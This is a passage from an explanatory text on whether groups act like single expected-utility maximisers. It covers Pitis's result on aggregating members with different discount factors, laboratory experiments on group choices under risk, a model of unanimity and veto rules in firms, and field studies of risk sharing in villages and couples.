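The couples who saved together in earlier examples also agreed about how much the future matters. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows what can go wrong without that agreement. The paper is about artificial agents that serve several people or goals, but its main example is procrastination.

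Each day, someone can work or play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and each day's delay halves its value. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth of its value with each day's delay. Adding up the two objectives gives these values:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

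The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow, and every day after that, the same calculation favours one more day of play. The person therefore always plays, which is the worst plan in the table. Two people who shared a decision and added up their utilities would have the same problem if one cared about play and the other about work.

Pitis proves that this difficulty is general. Suppose the members and the group satisfy the vNM axioms, the group satisfies Pareto indifference, and today's preferences about tomorrow's choices always match tomorrow's preferences. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group maximises a weighted sum with weights w₁ and w₂. Seen from today, the members' future utilities count for w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂, where γ₁ and γ₂ are their discount factors, here 0.5 and 0.9. If the group uses the same weights tomorrow and has its own discount factor γ, consistency requires

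w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ.

If both weights are nonzero, the two discount factors must be equal. The algebra is the same as for beliefs, with discount factors in place of probabilities.

The solution is to multiply each member's weight by their discount factor after every step. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while one more day of play followed by work is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the person keeps to the plan. The value of a day's play therefore depends on what came before, which is what "non-Markovian" means in the title. With constant discount factors, the group needs to remember only how much time has passed. If discounting depends on what the group does, the group must keep one running number for each member.

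One drawback of consistency is that the more patient member's preferences gradually dominate. Work's weight relative to play's grows by a factor of 1.8 each day and is about 357 times its original level after ten days. Another is that the first day's preferences govern all later days, even if the members' tastes change.

Pitis suggests a compromise in which current preferences gradually replace the inherited weights. In one example, tastes shift over ten days towards playing once every ten days. If the group keeps 98% of the inherited weights at each step, it plays once, works for 50 days and then plays every tenth day. This schedule is worth 3.198 by the first day's preferences, compared with 3.200 for the original plan.

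## Do real groups behave like one expected-utility maximiser?

The theorems establish which groups could have a single utility function, but not whether actual groups act on one. Economists have tested this by watching small groups choose between lotteries in the laboratory and by studying how couples and villages handle money. Their results can be hard to interpret, because a group may fail to act like one expected-utility maximiser if its members violate expected utility theory themselves, if they share risk inefficiently, or if their joint choices fit no single utility function.

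A group can fail in one of these ways without failing in the others. Suppose two partners always split their money equally, which is inefficient because one is much more willing to take risks than the other. If they choose between risks by adding up their expected utilities with fixed weights, they still maximise the expected value of one function of their total income x, a₁u₁(x/2) + a₂u₂(x/2).

### Do groups avoid clear mistakes?

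An expected-utility maximiser who prefers more money to less respects stochastic dominance, so choosing a lottery with a lower chance of the same prize is a mistake rather than a matter of taste.

Charness, Karni and Levin (2007), in *Individual and Group Decision Making Under Risk*, tested this with students in California. The experiment used two sets of six cards, whose colours depended on which of two equally likely situations applied. In one, the left-hand set had four black cards and two white, and the right-hand set was all black. In the other, the left-hand set had two black cards and four white, and the right-hand set was all white. The students saw one card from the left-hand set, put it back, learned which colour would win a prize, and chose a set to draw from.

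Suppose the first card was black and black wins. The chance that the right-hand set is all black is then 2/3, or 6/9, while the left-hand set offers a 5/9 chance of a black card. The students should therefore switch to the right. In a simpler task, the experimenters just offered a choice between a 5/9 and a 6/9 chance of the prize. The table shows how often people made the wrong choice:

| Task | Alone | Pairs | Groups of three |
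|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing cards | 29.4% | 24.3% | 9.2% |
| Direct choice of odds | 8.7% | 3.0% | 0% |

In the card task, individuals and pairs did not differ significantly, but groups of three did significantly better than both. If three people each erred independently 29.4% of the time, their majority vote would be wrong about 21% of the time. Charness and colleagues get a similar figure, 20%, from a model in which anyone who knows the right answer persuades the others. The actual groups' error rate was less than half of either figure, so talking seems to help even when nobody starts out with the right answer.

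These groups came closer to expected utility theory than their members did, but only on a requirement that many rival theories share. The experiment did not test the independence axiom.

### Majority votes and the Allais paradox

The best-known tests of independence come from the economist Maurice Allais. In one version, people choose between a safe option, such as €18 for certain, and a risky option that may pay €24.50 or nothing. They then choose again with both chances of winning divided by four. The second choice is equivalent to a 25% chance of facing the first and a 75% chance of getting nothing, so independence requires the same answer both times. Many people instead choose the safe option first and the risky one second, a pattern called the common-ratio effect. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* re-examined 143 versions of this test and found the effect in 59%, no effect in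 30% and the reverse effect in 10%.

Majority voting can't produce this pattern if every member maximises expected utility. Each member then votes the same way both times, so the result is the same too. Such a group can still have cyclical preferences, like the colleagues choosing a restaurant, but its votes on pairs of lotteries satisfy independence. A single member who violates independence is enough to change this:

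| Member | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| First | Safe | Safe |
| Second | Risky | Risky |
| Third | Safe | Risky |
| Majority | Safe | Risky |

A group of three that decides by majority vote can violate expected utility theory even when two of its members obey it. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, consider a population in which 30% of people always choose the safe option, 30% always choose the risky one and 40% violate the theory by switching from safe to risky. They calculate that 56.8% of randomly drawn groups of three would switch.

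Voting can also cancel out violations. If 40% of people always choose the safe option, 30% switch from safe to risky and 30% switch from risky to safe, then 60% of individuals violate independence but only 43% of groups do.

Baillon and colleagues also ran an experiment with 156 students in Rotterdam, in sessions of three. Everyone first chose alone. Then 21 groups talked and decided by majority, 18 groups talked until they agreed unanimously, and the students in 13 control sessions kept choosing alone. Finally, everyone chose alone again. The researchers used the members' first answers to calculate how each group would have voted without discussion, which let them separate the effect of voting from the effect of discussion.

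In one task, one lottery dominated the other, but this was hard to recognise because its prizes looked worse at a glance. It had a €35 prize in place of a €30 one, and €10 in place of some of the €5 prizes. In the majority groups, the share of correct choices rose from 43% when members chose alone to 64% when they chose together. In the unanimity groups, it rose from 32% to 49%. The controls improved too, from 43% to 49%.

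Voting without discussion would have given only 42% and 22% correct choices in the two kinds of group, because most students started out wrong. Baillon and colleagues credit both voting and discussion for the improvement, but these figures suggest that nearly all of it came from discussion. Groups in which nobody argued from dominance did no better than the controls. In groups where somebody did, the members still chose better when they later decided alone.

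Discussion did not help in the common-ratio tasks. The table shows how often the students chose the safe option first and the risky one second:

| Treatment | First stage, alone | Second stage | Third stage, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority groups | 38.9% | 56.2% | 43.0% |
| Unanimity groups | 45.0% | 58.9% | 49.6% |
| Controls, always alone | 38.5% | 38.7% | 33.8% |

The groups violated independence more often than their members had alone, and about as often as the simulated votes predicted. The increase therefore came from combining the members' choices, and most of it disappeared when the groups split up.

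The students also faced a second kind of Allais task. In one example, they chose between €8 for certain and a lottery with a 20% chance of €25, a 60% chance of €8 and a 20% chance of nothing. The second choice replaced the 60% chance of €8 that both options share with a 60% chance of nothing. Independence again requires the same answer both times. The most common violation was the reverse of the usual one, with students taking the riskier option in the first choice and the safer option in the second. Violations became slightly less common in the second stage, but they did so among the controls too, so working in a group doesn't explain the drop.

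The experiment therefore shows that voting can amplify members' own violations of independence. Since about half the students' individual pairs of answers violated independence, the experiment doesn't show how a group of consistent expected-utility maximisers would behave.

### Which theory fits pairs best?

An earlier experiment on the common-ratio effect found that the choices pairs agreed on showed almost the same pattern of inconsistency as individuals' choices (Bone, Hey and Suckling, 1999, *Are Groups More (or Less) Consistent Than Individuals?*). With one exception, it found no sign that taking part in a pair made individuals more consistent.

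Morone and Morone (2012), in *Are small groups expected utility?*, examined which theory best describes a pair's choices as a whole. They gave 38 students in Bari 100 choices between lotteries with prizes from €25 to €175. The students first chose alone and later faced the same 100 choices in random, anonymous pairs, communicating by computer. Morone and Morone then fitted five theories to each person's and each pair's choices. The theories included expected utility and disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to results worse than the sure amount they would accept in place of the lottery.

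For individuals, expected utility and disappointment aversion did about equally well, with average ranks of 2.66 and 2.68 out of five. For pairs, disappointment aversion came first with an average rank of 2.11, and expected utility came third with 2.84. The paper concludes that small groups do not maximise expected utility even if their members do.

The evidence for this conclusion is weak. At the 5% significance level, disappointment aversion fitted better than expected utility for 47% of pairs and 32% of individuals. At the stricter 1% level, it did so for only one pair (5%) and 16% of individuals. People also always chose in pairs after choosing alone, so practice or boredom could explain some of the difference.

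The published version, Morone and Morone (2014), *Estimating individual and group preference functionals using experimental data*, reverses the earlier version's main finding. Expected utility performs best for both individuals and pairs, although disappointment aversion still does relatively better for pairs than for individuals. This kind of experiment comes closest to testing whether one utility function can describe a group, and the results don't rule out that it can.

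### Who has to say yes?

A firm may approve a project only if every manager agrees, or it may let any one manager approve it. Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, model how these rules affect a firm's attitude to risk. The unitary actor assumption is the common practice in business research of treating a firm as one person with one set of goals.

In the model, managers judge projects with random error. A manager whose utility from a project is u approves it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u)), so a project with zero utility has an even chance. If two managers each approve a project with probability 0.5 and their errors are independent, a firm that needs both approvals accepts it with probability 0.25, and a firm that needs only one accepts it with probability 0.75. Csaszar and Eklund then work out what utility function would make a single person approve projects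 with the same probabilities as the firm.

Suppose a project yields a sure gain or loss of x, one manager's utility is 5 + x and the other's is −5 + 3x. Under unanimity, the firm's utility is close to the lowest of three numbers: each manager's utility and the sum of the two. If either can approve, it is close to the highest of the three. Csaszar and Eklund apply these functions to a bet with equal chances of winning and losing 10:

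| Rule | Utility of losing 10 | Utility of winning 10 | Expected utility of the bet | Equivalent sure amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | −40 | 15 | −12.5 | −2.5 |
| Either can approve | −5 | 40 | 17.5 | 4.4 |

The first firm would accept the bet only if the chance of winning were at least 73%, and the second would accept it at 11%. Requiring unanimity therefore makes the firm act more risk-averse, and letting any one manager approve makes it more risk-seeking. The gap between the two thresholds grows with the number of managers.

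These figures depend on using a utility function derived from votes on sure results to evaluate bets, which seems doubtful. Both managers have straight-line utility functions, so both are indifferent between this bet and a sure zero. Under unanimity, however, the firm's function gives the sure zero a utility of about −5 and the bet −12.5, which violates Pareto indifference. We should expect this from Harsanyi's theorem, because the firm's function is not a weighted sum of the managers' utilities.

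If the managers voted on the bet itself, their votes would depend only on its average payout. Under unanimity, the firm would be more likely than not to accept the bet if the chance of winning were above 58%. If either manager could approve it alone, that threshold would fall to 25%. The voting rule still matters because it raises or lowers the average payout that the firm demands. Under unanimity, the firm would usually turn down even a sure gain of 1, and that refusal has nothing to do with risk.

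Csaszar and Eklund suggest that others test the model in the laboratory. The Rotterdam experiment wasn't designed to test it, but its unanimity groups took more risk than we might expect from the model. In the tasks with the shared 60% chance, they chose the risky option both times in 63% of cases, compared with 31% when the same students chose alone.

The two findings are compatible, because the students had to agree on one of two lotteries and neither was the default. A veto favours caution only if the group gets the safe option when its members disagree. This may be one reason studies of group risk-taking conflict. Baillon and colleagues cite some that found groups bolder than individuals and others that found them more cautious.

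### Do partners divide risks efficiently?

A group utility of money depends on members dividing every total in the best way. In the 1999 experiment on the common-ratio effect, 23 pairs also had to agree how to divide the winnings from each of 12 lotteries. All but one pair split the winnings equally every time, which is inefficient unless the partners are equally risk-averse.

To find out why, Bone, Hey and Suckling (2000), in *A simple risk-sharing experiment*, ran a new experiment with 60 pairs. Each person first divided £20 into two amounts, one to be paid if a green ball was drawn, which had probability 2/3, and the other if a red ball was drawn. A bold person might put £18 on green and £2 on red, while a cautious person might choose £12 and £8. This pair would then have to share £30 if the ball was green and £10 if it was red, without knowing how the experimenters had chosen those totals.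 An equal split would give each of them £15 or £5, but both would prefer the amounts they had chosen for themselves, which add up to the same totals.

Some pairs chose only between the equal split and this efficient one. Others could propose any division, with the equal split as the default. A third set could also exchange the lottery for a guaranteed £20. Two pairs dropped out because of a computer fault.

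| What the pairs had to settle | Better than an equal split for both | Equal split of the lottery | Worse than an equal split for at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal or efficient split | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Any division | 12 | 4 | 5 |
| Any division, and whether to take the £20 | 4 | 10 | 7 |

(The table leaves out three pairs whose members had made identical choices, and the first row counts one pair that never agreed as an equal split.)

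Most pairs shared risk efficiently, or at least improved on the equal split, when they only had to decide on the division. When they also had to choose between the lottery and the £20, most settled on equal shares. The seven pairs in the bottom right corner all took the £20 and split it equally. Their messages rarely mentioned fairness, so Bone and colleagues think equal shares appealed mainly because they were simple.

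This is awkward for the theory of risk sharing, because a group that chooses among risks usually has to settle both questions at once. But one utility function can still describe the choices of a pair that shares inefficiently, as it did for the partners who always split their money equally.

### Villages, castes and relatives

Farmers in poor villages face large risks from weather and illness, and often help each other with gifts and loans. If they share these risks efficiently, each household's consumption depends only on the total available to the village. Economists have tested this by checking whether a household consumes more when its own income rises, after allowing for changes in the village's total. Most of these studies found that it does, and so rejected efficient risk sharing.

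Mazzocco and Saini (2008), in *Testing Efficient Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences*, point out that these tests assume that all households have the same attitude to risk. Suppose the two households in a village have exponential utility, with risk tolerances of 1 and 3, and share risk efficiently. If their total consumption rises from 8 to 12, the cautious household's consumption might rise from 2 to 3 and the other's from 6 to 9. A test that requires both to rise by 2 will wrongly reject efficiency.

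Efficient sharing would lead to the same consumption whichever household earned the extra 4. But suppose the bold household earned all of it because it had planted a riskier crop. Its high income then seems to explain its high consumption. Mazzocco and Saini show that the standard test can go wrong in this way whenever bolder households choose incomes that vary more with the fortunes of the whole village.

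Their own method traces how each household's consumption varies with total consumption, and assumes only that people want more and are risk-averse. It also tests whether households have the same attitude to risk. If they do, a household with a larger weight consumes more than one with a smaller weight, whatever the total. If one household consumes more in bad years and the other consumes more in good years, their attitudes to risk must differ.

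Using data from rural India, Mazzocco and Saini (2012) strongly rejected the hypothesis that households have the same attitude to risk. They also rejected efficient risk sharing within villages, but not within castes, so the caste may be the group that actually shares risk. In their 2008 draft, the standard test had rejected efficiency within castes too, which made their new method look essential. But Shrinivas and Fafchamps (2018) showed that the published article had misreported the standard test's results. The corrected results weaken the case that differences in risk preferences matter.

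Mazzocco and Saini also describe a test by Sam Schulhofer-Wohl that allows for different attitudes to risk. It needs fewer years of data than theirs, but it assumes a particular form of utility function and cannot show whether households' attitudes differ. Schulhofer-Wohl later worked with Chiappori, Samphantharak and colleagues on *Heterogeneity and Risk Sharing in Village Economies*, a study of villages in Thailand. Among households with relatives in the same village, they could not reject full insurance, in which households share all their risks efficiently. They estimated each household's risk aversion from its consumption and found large differences. In most villages, these estimates were positively correlated with estimates based on how the households invested their wealth.

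The studies of castes and Thai relatives are the best field evidence that some groups meet the conditions for a group utility of money. But they failed to reject efficiency, which is weaker than confirming it, and they examined how households divide a total, not how a caste or an extended family chooses among risks.

The rejection for whole villages is also open to interpretation, because efficient shares depend on more than the total if households disagree about probabilities.

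### Couples who invest together

Besides sharing risks, couples choose which ones to take. Inkmann and colleagues also studied 6,158 Australian couples surveyed between 2002 and 2022. Each partner reported how much financial risk they were willing to take, on a scale from 1 (substantial risks) to 4 (none). In almost half the couples, the partners gave different answers.

The theory predicts that, among couples with the same average risk aversion, those whose partners differ more in risk aversion will take more risk together, because the less risk-averse partner can bear most of it. In the simulations, couples with relative risk aversions of 2 and 8 put about 25% more of their wealth into stocks than couples in which both partners had 5. Making the partners' earnings rise and fall almost in step, which leaves them less able to insure each other's wages, reduced the share of wealth in stocks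 by only about 2%.

The survey results fit this prediction among couples who owned stocks. These couples held an average of 43% of their financial wealth in stocks, and each additional point of difference between the partners went with a share 1.3 percentage points higher. But couples with a one-point larger difference were 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points less likely to own any stocks. Inkmann and colleagues suggest that couples who can share risk well save less, so fewer of them find it worth paying the costs of entering the stock market. Alternatively, partners who disagree about risk may fail to agree on investing at all.

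The larger holdings could also arise without efficient sharing, if one partner in each couple made all the investment decisions. Among stock owners, the share held in stocks was about 10 percentage points lower for each one-point rise in the partners' average risk aversion. If the deciding partner responded to their own risk aversion in the same way, a one-point gap between partners would raise the share by about 5 points when the bolder partner decided and lower it by about 5 when the more cautious one did. The observed rise of 1.3 points would follow if the bolder partner decided in about 63% of couples. This is plausible, because Inkmann and colleagues cite evidence that husbands are on average both more willing to take risks and more influential in household decisions. Many of these couples might then invest like one expected-utility maximiser because only one partner makes the decisions.
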